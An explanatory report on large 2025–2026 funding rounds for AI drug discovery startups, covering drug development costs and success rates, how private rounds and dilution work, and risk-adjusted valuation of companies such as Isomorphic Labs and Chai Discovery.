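# Large funding rounds for AI drug discovery startups: what the money buys and what it has produced

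## How a new drug is developed and how a startup pays for it

AI drug discovery uses machine learning to choose what a new medicine should act on in the body, or to find or design a molecule that acts on it. By September 2026, startups in this field were raising very large sums. Enveda Biosciences, a Colorado company that looks for drugs among the molecules of plants and microbes, raised $311 million that month (Wu 2026, *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*). In November, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company controlled by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $5 billion (Jensen 2026, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*). By the end of August, Insilico Medicine had signed licensing deals worth about $7.3 billion that year with drug companies including Eli Lilly, Servier and Takeda (Yicai Global, *AI-Driven Drug Development Enters Validation Phase; Talent Competition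 Intensifies*). The benefit to patients was unproven. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told Yicai Global that no data yet showed whether AI can drastically improve the success rate of new drugs, since no drug developed entirely with AI had reached the market.

### From target to approval

Developing a new drug starts with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers then look for a hit, a molecule that binds to the target at all. Next they choose a lead, a molecule worth improving, and alter it over many rounds until they have a candidate, one good enough for safety studies. By conventional methods, finding a hit takes about one year, getting from a hit to a lead about one and a half years, and turning the lead into a candidate about two years, according to 林 (2026) in *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？*. Researchers then test the candidate in animals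 to look for toxic effects and work out a safe first dose for people. All the work through these animal tests is called preclinical, or nonclinical.

Trials in people follow in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests for the first signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests for benefit in a large group of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, for approval to sell the drug.

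*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) is a good source for the time and cost of developing a drug. It bases its estimates on FDA records and thousands of trial contracts signed between 2000 and 2018. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) uses newer data on success rates, covering 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 in Biomedtracker, a commercial database.

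| Stage | Length in months | People per trial | Cash cost, millions of 2018 dollars | Share that moves on (Sertkaya and colleagues) | Share that moves on (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 31.2 | – | 11.8 | 68.0% | – |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 7.1 | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 21.0 | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 89.3 | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | – | 2.6 | 88.3% | 91.8% |

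The phases overlap, so their lengths do not add up to the total time. The path from nonclinical work to approval takes just under ten years, counting from the start of each stage to the start of the next.

Chancellor's rates multiply to 6.7%, or about one approval for every 15 programmes that enter Phase 1. Earlier analyses of the same database put the share at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The rates that Sertkaya and colleagues took from older literature imply about 12.5%, nearly double Chancellor's figure. Different counting methods can account for part of such gaps. Chancellor counts each drug-disease pair separately, so a drug that fails in three cancers and works in a fourth appears as three failures and one success.

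A "failure" in these statistics does not always mean that the drug did not work. Companies also drop drugs that have lost their market to a rival, which Chancellor describes as a leading cause of discontinuation. The share of programmes that passed Phase 1 fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23, because companies increasingly enrol patients at this stage, look for early signs of an effect and stop weak drugs before the expensive trials begin. The chance of approval depends as much on the disease as on the period. From Phase 1, it ranges from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Anyone who claims that AI-discovered drugs beat the average therefore needs to specify which diseases and years that average covers.

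### Why the trials take most of the money and see most of the failures

Based on the averages in the table, a drug that passes every stage at the first attempt costs about $132 million in cash by the time it is approved. The three phases of trials account for $117 million of that, and Phase 3 alone for $89 million. Phase 3 costs the most because it needs many more patients. Each Phase 3 trial enrols 630 people, compared with 51 in a Phase 1 trial, and runs for more than three years, and a company typically needs two or three of them. The cost per patient is lower in Phase 3, at about $53,000 compared with about $81,000 in Phase 1.

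Drugs often fail in trials because that is where they are first tested against the disease in humans. A molecule can bind its target tightly and still do nothing for patients if the target matters less in people than it did in cells or mice. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry for computer models of molecules, said at a Shanghai industry forum that 林 covered that there are good computational models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but none of a patient. At Chancellor's rates, of 1,000 programmes entering Phase 1, about 527 stop there, 341 stop in Phase 2, 60 in Phase 3 and 6 at regulatory review, leaving about 67 that are approved.

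But the cash spent on a single drug understates the cost of early work, because only 8.5% of the candidates that enter nonclinical studies ever reach the market. The cost of each approved drug therefore includes laboratory and animal work on about 12 candidates. That work comes to roughly $139 million, close to the $154 million for Phase 3 when failures are counted the same way. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a drug, including studies after approval, at $172.7 million in cash, $515.8 million including failures, and $879.3 million after adding the 11% yearly return that investors could have earned elsewhere. The nonclinical share of the total rises from 6.8% in the first estimate to 40.2% in the last, because most candidates fail and because a company waits longest to recover the money it spends at this stage.

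A tool that only makes early research cheaper would still be worth having. Halving the nonclinical cost would save about $69 million per approved drug, before counting the cost of capital. Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 36% to 50% would save about $84 million, because each approval would require fewer candidates. These are rough estimates, and the nonclinical figure is the least certain part of them because Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data and scaled it from a ratio in an older study. Published estimates of the full cost of a drug range from $314 million to $4.46 billion. Bilodeau (2026) quotes $2.6 billion in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, well above Sertkaya's average.

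### Where AI comes in

Companies use AI mostly before the trials start. Models help them choose targets, search for hits, propose new molecules and predict which changes to a lead will improve it. At Innovent Biologics, a Chinese drug company, AI now generates about 20% of the new molecules and the chemistry team generates the rest, the company's head of AI drug discovery said in *蹭热点还是真AI，资本开始追问药企何时能盈利* (金, 2026). She said a chemist reads many patents and works through 50 or 60 molecules before finding a direction, while a model can learn from more than a thousand patented molecules at once.

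Insilico puts its times for the three discovery steps at 2, 4 and 11 months, a total of 17 months instead of four and a half years. 林 also reports a cost saving of more than 90%, comparing conventional figures of $94 million, $166 million and $414 million with Insilico's $0.2 million, $0.4 million and $2 million. That comparison is hard to accept, because the two sets of figures seem to measure different things. If the whole nonclinical stage costs about $12 million in cash per candidate, the conventional total of $674 million for discovery must be a cost per approved drug, which includes many failures and years of capital charges. Insilico's figures look like the cost of a single programme.

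The same problem affects a claim from MindRank, a Chinese startup with some 40 research staff. Its founder told an investment summit in October 2026 that the company had taken an obesity pill from project start to Phase 3 in four and a half years for $23 million, and that American companies need more than eight years and $300 million, according to 上观新闻's *AI制药“超级效率”赋予中国“超级机遇”* (2026). Sertkaya's averages put the cash cost of one candidate up to the end of Phase 2 at about $40 million, so $23 million is a good result but much less remarkable than the founder's comparison suggests. The $23 million also covers a single programme that survived, and the pill acts on GLP-1, a target that earlier drugs had already shown to work in people.

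Some of the early work is hard to do with software. A chemist still has to make the molecule. In Yicai Global's *AI Innovation, Global Partnerships Are Hot Topics*, an executive of the Beijing company DP Technology called this step a bottleneck, especially for complex small molecules and ring-shaped peptides.

AI has done less so far in the trials themselves. Liu Tong, an investment director at a Shanghai state fund, said at the October summit that AI was still concentrated in the early stages and did not yet fully serve clinical development, where the larger costs lie. A few startups are trying to change this, including Natural Constant in Wuxi, which wants to use computation to judge which drugs should stop at Phase 2, before anyone pays for Phase 3. Without progress of that kind, faster discovery shifts costs to the trials. Ren told Yicai Global that AI lets Insilico double the number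 of candidates entering preclinical work on the same budget. If those candidates fail at the usual rates, the industry gets more approved drugs, but somebody has to pay for about twice as many trials.

Regulators require trial data showing that a drug is safe and benefits patients, whether or not AI was used to design it.

### Three kinds of company

Some AI companies sell software to drug companies that do their own research. Security matters to these customers. Innovent's AI head told 金 that large drug companies dislike sending their data to a cloud service and prefer a model that runs on their own machines, with the supplier paid to keep improving it. Installing such a system is slow. Innovent finished its data centre only in mid-2026, and results arrived six to eight months later than planned. A software company is paid early and carries little of the risk that a drug fails, but it usually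 has no share in a drug that succeeds.

Other companies design drugs for partners. The partner names a target or picks a molecule the startup has already made, pays some money upfront, promises more if the drug advances, and in most cases runs the costly trials itself. Demand is strong, partly because large drug companies need replacements for products whose patents are about to expire. *China AI drug-design deals swell as US scrutiny mounts* (Zhang, 2026) describes them buying into Chinese AI work for this reason. Insilico earned $106 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year before, and turned a loss into a profit of $35.5 million. That income is a small fraction of the $7.3 billion its deals would bring if everything went well.

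Other companies, such as Enveda, develop their own drugs. Enveda's system identifies molecules in living things, predicts their structure and function, and ranks them by promise. Its chemists turn the best ones into drugs, and Wu reports that three are in human testing. Such a company keeps most of the gain from a success but pays for all the failures, so it needs by far the most capital.

Few firms fit into just one group. Insilico licenses out molecules and has also taken its own lung-disease drug, rentosertib, into Phase 3. Investors mostly value these mixed firms as drug companies. A venture investor at 5Y Capital told 金 that a handful of firms with original model designs have valuations like those of the leading AI laboratories, while all others are ultimately valued on how many good drug programmes they can deliver in a given time.

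### How a private funding round works

A private company raises money by creating new shares and selling them. Suppose a startup has 80 million shares and investors agree to buy 20 million new ones at $5 each. The company receives $100 million and now has 100 million shares, of which the new investors own 20%. At $5 a share, the whole company is priced at $500 million, which is called the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, $400 million.

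Investors paid for only one fifth of the shares, and the $500 million valuation applies their price per share to the whole company. This tends to overstate the value of the older shares, because venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company later sells for a low price.

If the startup's drug does well in Phase 1, the company might sell another 20% of itself for $200 million, at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The first investors' stake would shrink from 20% to 16%, but on paper it would be worth $160 million, compared with the $100 million they paid. If the trial goes badly, the company might raise only $100 million at a post-money valuation of $250 million. It would have to sell 40% of itself, leaving the first investors with 12%, worth $30 million. A wealthy owner can avoid much of this dilution.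 For example, Isomorphic had raised $2.7 billion from outside investors by August 2026, while Alphabet kept at least 75% of the shares (Buntz, 2026, *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026*).

A startup that develops its own drugs has nothing to sell until approval, perhaps a decade after it begins, so it lives on investors' money and on payments from partners where it can get them. Investors prefer to pay in stages rather than all at the start because, as the table of costs shows, most of the money is spent after Phase 2, and most candidates have failed by then. Taking one average candidate through Phase 1 costs about $19 million, Phase 2 costs another $21 million, and Phase 3 and the review cost the remaining $92 million. At Chancellor's rates, only 13 of every 100 programmes that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 3, so an investor who waits for the Phase 2 result never spends the $92 million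 on the other 87. Raising money in stages also suits the founders if things go well, because each success raises the share price and they give up less of the company for the same cash. Startups often raise far more than these sums, since a company may carry many programmes at once (Enveda was evaluating 17 in June) and must also pay for laboratories, computing and salaries.

A startup usually raises a seed round first, then Series A, B, C and so on. The letters give only the order of the rounds, not the company's age or how far its drugs have progressed. Enveda had three drugs in trials when it raised its Series E in September. Isomorphic raised its $2.1 billion Series B in May, five years after its founding, without having disclosed a clinical candidate, as BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* notes. Many of the very large Series A and B rounds went to companies founded five or more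 years earlier, some with drugs already in trials, according to an analysis by the data firm PitchBook quoted in BioSpace.

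## The funding rounds of 2025 and 2026

By late September 2026, AI drug discovery startups were frequently raising large rounds. The trade publication BioPharma Dive charted them in *This week in charts* (Wu, 2026), which described "a string of" venture capital megarounds, meaning private funding rounds of $100 million or more. On 23 September, that same week, Enveda announced its $311 million round and Basecamp Research (2026), which designs treatments with AI models it calls EDEN, announced one of $140 million.

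The table lists these and other rounds from the two years. Several come from *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, a review of the year's news by Dogum, the editor of Drug Discovery Online. The Chai Discovery figures come from *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms* (Dina, 2026). The table is incomplete, especially for 2025. It leaves out Lila Sciences, Xaira, Formation Bio and Iambic, as well as privately held Chinese companies. Dashes mark missing details.

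| Date | Company | Amount | Round | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Isomorphic Labs | $600 million | First | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | Chai Discovery | $70 million | Series A | – | – |
| December 2025 | Chai Discovery | $130 million | Series B | – | $1.3 billion |
| May 2026 | Isomorphic Labs | $2.1 billion | Series B | Thrive Capital | – |
| July 2026 | Chai Discovery | $400 million | Series C | Index Ventures | $3.8 billion |
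| 23 September 2026 | Enveda | $311 million | Series E | – | – |
| 23 September 2026 | Basecamp Research | $140 million | Series C | S32 | – |
| 23 October 2026 | Pathos AI | $237 million | Series E | Bristol Myers Squibb | – |
| 10 November 2026 | PsiThera | $25 million | – | Samsara BioCapital, Lightstone Ventures | – |
| 17 November 2026 | Isomorphic Labs | $5 billion | Series C | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | Undisclosed |
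| 18 November 2026 | Boltz | $110 million | Series A | Bessemer Venture Partners | – |

### Isomorphic and everyone else

The eleven rounds total $9.1 billion. Isomorphic raised $7.7 billion of that, including $7.1 billion in 2026. The other six rounds that year totaled $1.2 billion, an average of about $200 million.

Isomorphic declined to disclose a valuation for the November round, according to a Reuters report cited in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the company investors received for their $5 billion. They would have received 20% at a post-money valuation of $25 billion, or 10% at $50 billion.

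Isomorphic Labs (2026) said investors offered more in the round than the company wanted to take. It plans to spend the money on its drug design software, on new models of biology, on partnerships to study how diseases work, and on the staff and systems needed to run trials. It has not yet tested a drug in people, though it reports positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease and says its first programmes are moving towards trials. $5 billion would pay for nine or ten new medicines at Sertkaya's average cost, which includes failures but excludes the cost of capital.

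The round came during a selloff in technology shares, which Jensen attributes to the downfall of Nvidia's chief executive and to election results that showed voters' anger about data centres. Isomorphic's investors seemed unfazed, but a round this large takes time to negotiate, and they may have settled the terms before the worst of the news.

Chai, a San Francisco company that builds models for designing drug molecules, is the only company in the table with known valuations at two dates. Dina describes the increase from $1.3 billion to $3.8 billion in seven months as nearly a tripling. Earlier shareholders gained somewhat less, because the $3.8 billion presumably includes the $400 million of new cash. If both figures are post-money, the value of the existing shares rose from $1.3 billion to $3.4 billion, and the price per share rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Chai sold only about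 a tenth of the company in each of the two rounds.

The other companies have different plans for the money. Boltz, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and publishes open-source models of biological molecules, will spend its $110 million on computing, data and hiring. Boltz reports partnerships with six of the world's 20 largest drug companies, according to Dogum. Pathos uses AI agents to combine clinical, genetic and commercial information to help it decide how to develop cancer drugs and which patients to treat with them. Basecamp will start with treatments that alter a patient's cells inside the body.

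PsiThera raised $25 million, one two-hundredth of Isomorphic's Series C, for a narrower purpose. It is developing a pill that blocks TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. The money will pay for choosing a candidate, running the studies needed before the company can ask to start a trial, and advancing a second programme. Sertkaya's average for nonclinical work was about $12 million per candidate, so $25 million is a plausible budget for a company at this stage.

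### Who puts up the money

Many of the investors usually back technology firms, and several have invested in more than one AI drug discovery startup. Sequoia co-led Isomorphic's Series C and took part in Chai's. Thrive has invested in both companies. Andreessen Horowitz joined Isomorphic's November round and was already an investor in Boltz. Garfinkle (2026) noted that Thrive led Isomorphic's Series B and a $5 billion round for the weapons maker Anduril within about a day of each other.

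Specialist biotech investors would struggle to fund a round like Isomorphic's by themselves. *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI’s ‘rapid ascent’* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Dimension, a Chai investor that focuses on the overlap between technology and biotech, raised an $800 million fund in July. The entire fund would cover 16% of Isomorphic's Series C, and Dimension has to spread its money widely, having invested in 35 companies by July.

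Some investors also have a business interest in the field. OpenAI has invested in Chai more than once, and Nvidia, which sells the chips these models run on, backed Basecamp. Among drug companies, Bristol Myers Squibb led Pathos's round and AbbVie's venture arm joined PsiThera's. Such investors may accept a lower return if the stake also brings them a customer or an early look at a drug.

Governments are involved too. Isomorphic's shareholders include Singapore's state-owned Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. In late September the US Department of War also began backing AI drug discovery, according to Babu (2026) in *Milestone Monday*, a column in the trade publication Capsul News. The amount and recipients are unclear, so the totals here exclude the department's commitment.

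### How concentrated the funding is

Across biotech as a whole, at least 68 companies raised more than $9.1 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, the highest first-half total since the start of 2022 (Wu, 2026, *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment*). Strong stock markets and a jump in dealmaking helped. Investors kept investing despite turmoil at the FDA and the threat of a US crackdown on investment in Chinese drugs.

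Most of the money went to a minority of startups. Megarounds supplied about 76% of it, or $6.9 billion, and smaller rounds supplied the remaining roughly $2.2 billion. Most of the companies that raised money already had drugs in testing. People who follow the industry told Wu they worried about small startups being left behind.

The share of the $9.1 billion that went to AI companies is uncertain, but Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round sets a minimum. BioPharma Dive counts only companies backed by any of 26 investment firms, so its total may not include that round. The round makes up 23% of the total if it was counted, or 19% of a combined $11.2 billion if it wasn't. The AI share must be higher, since other AI companies also raised money in those months.

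Isomorphic explains only part of the gap between large and small startups. If the $9.1 billion includes its round, the other companies raised about $7.0 billion, and megarounds still account for 69% of that. Investors were favouring large rounds across biotech, and AI companies benefited too.

As of September, AI-enabled companies also accounted for five of the year's ten largest biopharma venture rounds, according to *Milestone Monday* (Eluri, 2026). One of the five was Isomorphic's Series B, but AI companies also had four of the other nine, so their strong position by number of rounds doesn't depend on Isomorphic. Their position by dollars largely does, at least among the 2026 rounds in the table, where Isomorphic has 85% of the money.

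First-half figures also exclude most of the year's AI funding. Seven of the eight AI rounds listed for 2026 came after June and totaled $6.2 billion. Biopharma funding in general picked up after a quiet summer. The first half of September had five megarounds, as many as July and August combined, Babu wrote in the 21 September column. Enveda and Basecamp announced their rounds the following week.

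Eluri reports that investors say they have stopped funding companies just because they use the "AI" label, and that money is moving towards companies with drugs in trials. Enveda is one such company. But Isomorphic, which has no drug in trials, raised the largest round of the year. Investors may well have become choosier about ordinary startups while making an exception for a company run by Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures.

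Funding may also be concentrated because investors are starting to use the same tools. Lucie Ellis-Taitt, Eluri's colleague at Capsul News, reported in October that investors use AI models to screen biotech companies before meeting their founders. She worries that the models will all give similar assessments of the science. If so, a startup that fails one investor's screening could fail the others too. This explanation is speculative, and it's unlikely to account for rounds as large as Isomorphic's, which investors presumably examine closely.

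BioPharma Dive's comparison goes back only to the start of 2022, so it doesn't show whether venture funding has passed its level in 2021, the peak of the previous biotech boom. Stock market listings offer a partial comparison. Capsul News, Eluri's publication, reported that biotech listings had raised $8.89 billion in 2026 by early November, an average of $306.6 million each. That works out at 29 listings, compared with 107 in 2021, though the average was the highest in seven years. Public investors, like private ones, were putting larger sums into fewer companies.

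### Why published totals differ

The total for AI drug discovery funding depends on which companies are counted. A strict definition, limited to choosing targets and finding or designing molecules, would probably exclude Pathos, whose system guides the development of cancer drugs. A biotech database might also classify Boltz as a software company and leave it out. Excluding both lowers the 2026 total outside Isomorphic by 28%, from $1.22 billion to $0.88 billion. Capsul's count of the largest rounds uses a much looser term, "AI-enabled", which could describe almost any drug company that uses AI tools.

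Databases also have different entry rules. *Fierce Biotech Fundraising Tracker '26* (Russo, 2026) records only rounds of $50 million or more, so PsiThera's would not appear. Cutoffs like this make little difference to the total in dollars, but they leave out the small startups that Wu's sources are worried about. BioPharma Dive's rule leaves out even a heavily funded startup if none of the 26 firms has backed it, which matters more as technology investors and governments move into the field.

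Comparisons between countries depend on how a company's location is defined. Boltz began at MIT, but Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) describes it as a London company. Isomorphic and Basecamp are also based in London, though an American company controls Isomorphic. Counting all three as British gives London 88% of the money in the table's 2026 rounds. Classifying Boltz by its origin and Isomorphic by its owner would move nearly all of that to the United States.

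Some of Isomorphic's funding came from its parent, Alphabet, although Eluri describes the $7.7 billion as money from outside investors. Isomorphic Labs says that Alphabet made a "continued significant investment" in the November round, which also included GV and CapitalG, both Alphabet investment funds. The company's statement does not split the $5 billion between Alphabet and everyone else. Independent investors therefore put in less than $7.7 billion, possibly much less.

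An announced round can also exceed the cash a company has received. Investors sometimes pay in instalments and hold back the later ones until the company reaches an agreed goal, such as starting a trial. Headlines normally give the full amount. If the company misses the goal, it may never receive the rest, and few databases are later corrected.

Including partnerships inflates totals much more. In June, Insilico signed a collaboration with SK Biopharmaceuticals, a South Korean drug company, with a potential value of more than $2.5 billion. Dogum lists it alongside the funding rounds, where, counted in full, it would be the second-largest sum in the field that year, ahead of Isomorphic's Series B. But the full amount is due only if every milestone is met, while the money raised in a funding round doesn't depend on whether the drugs later work.

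Some totals also include money from outside startup funding rounds. Insilico's stock market listing raised about $293 million on 30 December 2025. The company received that cash, but it isn't venture capital, and a tally that includes listings will put it in 2025 even though Insilico could spend almost none of it before 2026. When Anthropic bought the startup Coefficient Bio in April 2026, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, the payment went to the startup's owners and did not fund its research. Including funds raised by venture firms can lead to double counting. If Dimension invests part of its $800 million in a startup, a total that includes both the fund and the startup's round counts that investment twice.

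Lazarus (2026), in *AI drug discovery leaders warn U.S. health funding cuts risk falling behind*, put the AI drug discovery market at $3.25 billion in June. Isomorphic's Series C alone was about one and a half times as large, although market size normally refers to a year's sales and so can't be compared directly with investment.

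## How investors value a company that has no medicine yet

A startup with no medicine has no sales to value, so investors estimate what a future drug would be worth if regulators approved it, then reduce that figure for the chance of failure, the years of waiting and the cost of the trials. The result is the risk-adjusted net present value, or rNPV. This method has become the de facto standard for valuing drug research, according to the consultancy Alacrita in *Risk-adjusted NPV is Notoriously Fallible*, though practitioners still argue about the inputs.

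### What one drug is worth

For a single drug, the formula is:

rNPV = p × V ÷ (1 + r)^T − the sum, over all remaining stages, of q × C ÷ (1 + r)^t

- V is the drug's value on the day of approval, meaning all its future profits expressed as one sum on that day.
- p is the probability, as of today, that the drug wins approval.
- T is the number of years until approval.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors could expect from other investments of similar risk.
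- C is the cost of a remaining stage such as Phase 2, q is the probability that the drug gets that far, and t is the number of years until the company pays for it.

Suppose a drug is about to enter Phase 1 and would be worth $2 billion at approval. Its chance of approval is 7.9%, the 2021 estimate from the database that Chancellor used. Approval is ten years away, about as long as the three phases and the FDA review would take end to end, and the discount rate is 10%. The expected value at approval is 7.9% of $2 billion, or $158 million. At 10% a year, money grows by a factor of 2.59 in ten years, so $158 million then is worth $61 million now, before subtracting costs.

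Based on Sertkaya's averages, the trials and review would cost about $120 million if the drug got through all of them. Most drugs stop before the expensive Phase 3, so at Chancellor's success rates the expected cost is $29 million, or about $22 million after discounting. That leaves an rNPV of roughly $39 million.

Small changes to the inputs can change the valuation a lot. *Valuation of Medical Innovation Handling with Uncertainty and Risk* suggests a discount rate of 9% for established drug companies and 12% for biotechs. At 12%, the $61 million falls to $51 million. Chancellor's newer approval rate of 6.7% has about the same effect. The value at approval is even harder to estimate, because it depends on prices, competitors and government policy a decade away. *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* gives an rNPV of $14.2 million for a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder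 of brain development. A tax credit and a priority review voucher, which entitles its holder to a faster FDA review and can be sold, raised that to $46.4 million.

The table shows how the example changes with faster development and with a higher success rate in Phase 2. The last column gives the number of such drugs whose combined value would be $3.8 billion, Chai's valuation in July.

| Case | Chance of approval | Years to approval | Value today, before costs | Drugs needed for $3.8 billion |
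|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7.9% | 10 | $61 million | 62 |
| Two years faster | 7.9% | 8 | $74 million | 52 |
| Phase 2 success of 40% instead of 29% | 10.9% | 10 | $84 million | 45 |
| Both | 10.9% | 8 | $102 million | 37 |

### What a $3.8 billion valuation assumes

By this method, Chai would need to own 62 drugs about to enter Phase 1 to be worth $3.8 billion, or nearly 100 after subtracting trial costs. At the usual success rate, 62 drugs would lead to about five approvals. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, so one startup would have to produce a tenth of a typical year's total. The expected cost of the trials would be about $1.8 billion, three times what Chai has raised since its founding in 2024. Even then, investors who bought in at $3.8 billion could expect a return of only 10% a year. Venture investors usually want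 much more, because many of their companies fail.

Chai sells access to its models rather than trying to take 62 drugs through trials itself, and in 2026 it signed deals with Eli Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis, as Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models* reports. If its customers own the drugs and Chai gets, for example, 5% of their value, the number of drugs needed rises from 62 to about 1,250.

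An investor who pays $3.8 billion must therefore expect more than an average portfolio of drugs. A few of the drugs may be worth far more than $2 billion each, or may succeed far more often than usual. The models may keep producing good candidates for decades, or may earn a lot of money themselves, regardless of how any particular drug does.

### Speed, cost and success

Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, estimated the effect of making each stage of development faster, cheaper or more successful, and concluded that higher success rates in trials would help most. They argued that the speed and cost of finding candidates, which AI companies often advertise, are the wrong things to improve. Choosing the right compound to take forward, and testing it well, therefore matters more than making compounds quickly. Most AI work at the time dealt with how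 to make a given compound, and much less with which compound to make.

A second paper led by Bender, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026, modelled the question again. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that improving success in trials, especially around Phase 2, again mattered more than equivalent improvements in speed or cost.

The result depends partly on which changes are treated as equivalent. In the example above, cutting the time to approval by a fifth raises the drug's value by 21%. Raising the Phase 2 success rate by a fifth, from 29% to 35%, increases the value by 20%. But cutting the Phase 2 *failure* rate by a fifth lifts the success rate from 29% to 43% and increases the drug's value by almost half, to $91 million.

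Szalay, who works at the AI drug company Turbine, writes in *AI in drug discovery* that 20% fewer failures at every step would halve the cost of a project. That is plausible, since at Chancellor's rates, 20% fewer failures in each phase and at review would reduce the number of drugs that must enter trials for each approval from 15 to about 7. But cutting failures by that much in every phase would be a far bigger achievement than "20%" suggests.

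The simple example also undervalues speed because it leaves out patents. *Valuation of Medical Innovation* assumes a patent life of 20 years, with approval in year 8 and another year before insurers or health services pay for the drug, which leaves 11 years of protected sales. A drug that arrives two years sooner has 13 years. If profits are the same each year, the extra sales raise the drug's value at approval by about 9%, and saving two years is then worth about $20 million instead of $13 million. That is close to the $23 million gain from raising Phase 2 success to 40%, about $3 million of which would be spent on sending more drugs into Phase 3.

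Cheaper discovery is worth less than either. Preclinical work costs about $17 million for each drug that reaches Phase 1, including the candidates that fail on the way, so halving that cost saves less than $9 million per drug. Szalay notes an exception for the earliest steps, where there are many experiments and each failure costs little, so running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often.

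Bender is right that higher success in Phase 2 would be the largest gain, since most drugs still fail and nobody can shorten a trial below the time a disease takes to respond. However, that gain remains a hope, while companies already report faster preclinical work. An investor can reasonably pay something for faster preclinical work, the smaller gain, if it is much more likely to happen.

Some investors may pay too much for speed. They account for the risk of failure with a very high discount rate instead of estimating p, the chance of success. In a survey of 242 biotech professionals described in Alacrita's *Valuing Pharmaceutical Assets*, those rates averaged 40.1% for early projects and 19.5% for late ones. Discounting $2 billion at 40.1% over ten years gives $69 million, close to the $61 million above. But saving two years at that rate nearly doubles the value, to $135 million. Because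 the discount for risk grows with every year of waiting, a faster drug is valued as if it were safer, even though reaching Phase 2 sooner doesn't make it more likely to work.

### The case for more attempts

Defenders of fast, cheap discovery reply that a company can use the savings to try more drugs, as Insilico does, and so win more approvals even at the usual success rate. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an early-stage biotech investor accepts that rising trial costs are the main reason drug development has become less productive. He still puts most of his effort into new discovery technologies because he expects AI to produce better medicines as well as more of them.

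The formula gives a rough test of this reply. An extra drug is worth attempting if its expected value exceeds the cost of its preclinical work and trials. If the drug would be worth $2 billion at approval, its chance of approval must be above about 5%. If AI halves the cost of preclinical work, that threshold falls to about 4%. An average drug's chance is well above both thresholds, so extra attempts should be profitable as long as they are nearly as good as the existing ones.

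These investments stop paying off if too many companies make similar drugs. If competition cuts the value at approval to $1 billion, the threshold rises to about 8%, and the average drug no longer meets it. Bruce Booth, a partner at the biotech investment firm Atlas Venture, expects this crowding. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his argument that AI models work best on targets and chemistry scientists already know well, and so will produce a large number of candidates for targets that are already popular. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the top eight targets. Patients may benefit if the best drug wins, but the average investor earns less. Booth, who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, expects the problem to worsen for three to five years before it improves.

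Drug developers were already crowding around the same targets. According to Shaywitz, Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, found that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply.

Approvals did not double with the pipeline. Formation Bio takes this as evidence that trials, not discovery, hold the industry back. Some of the gap is probably delay, since few drugs that entered development in 2020 would have been approved by 2024. Formation also has an interest in the argument because it develops drugs. It raised $600 million in October to tackle the trial bottleneck, according to Primack (2026), in *Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck*.

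Trying more drug candidates helps least when early tests poorly predict what happens in patients. Jack Scannell, another co-author of the 2026 paper, points out in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that the roughly 90% of projects that fail in people presumably worked well in mice and cell lines. If a test is misleading, running more candidates through it mostly produces more drugs that pass the test but fail in patients.

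### Valuing the company as software

Chai's valuation is easier to understand if investors see the company as a software business. pharmaphorum's *AI specialist Chai Discovery raises $400m* compares its latest model, Chai-3, to a computer-aided design suite for drug molecules. Engineers use this kind of software to draw machine parts. A company with such a product can sell it to many customers at little extra cost. Each customer's laboratory results might also improve the model, which would attract more customers and bring in more data.

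Investors often price software companies at a multiple of yearly revenue. At a multiple of ten, a $3.8 billion valuation would require $380 million in yearly revenue. Insilico, one of the field's largest earners, took in $106 million in the first half of 2026, and much of its income comes from licensing drugs.

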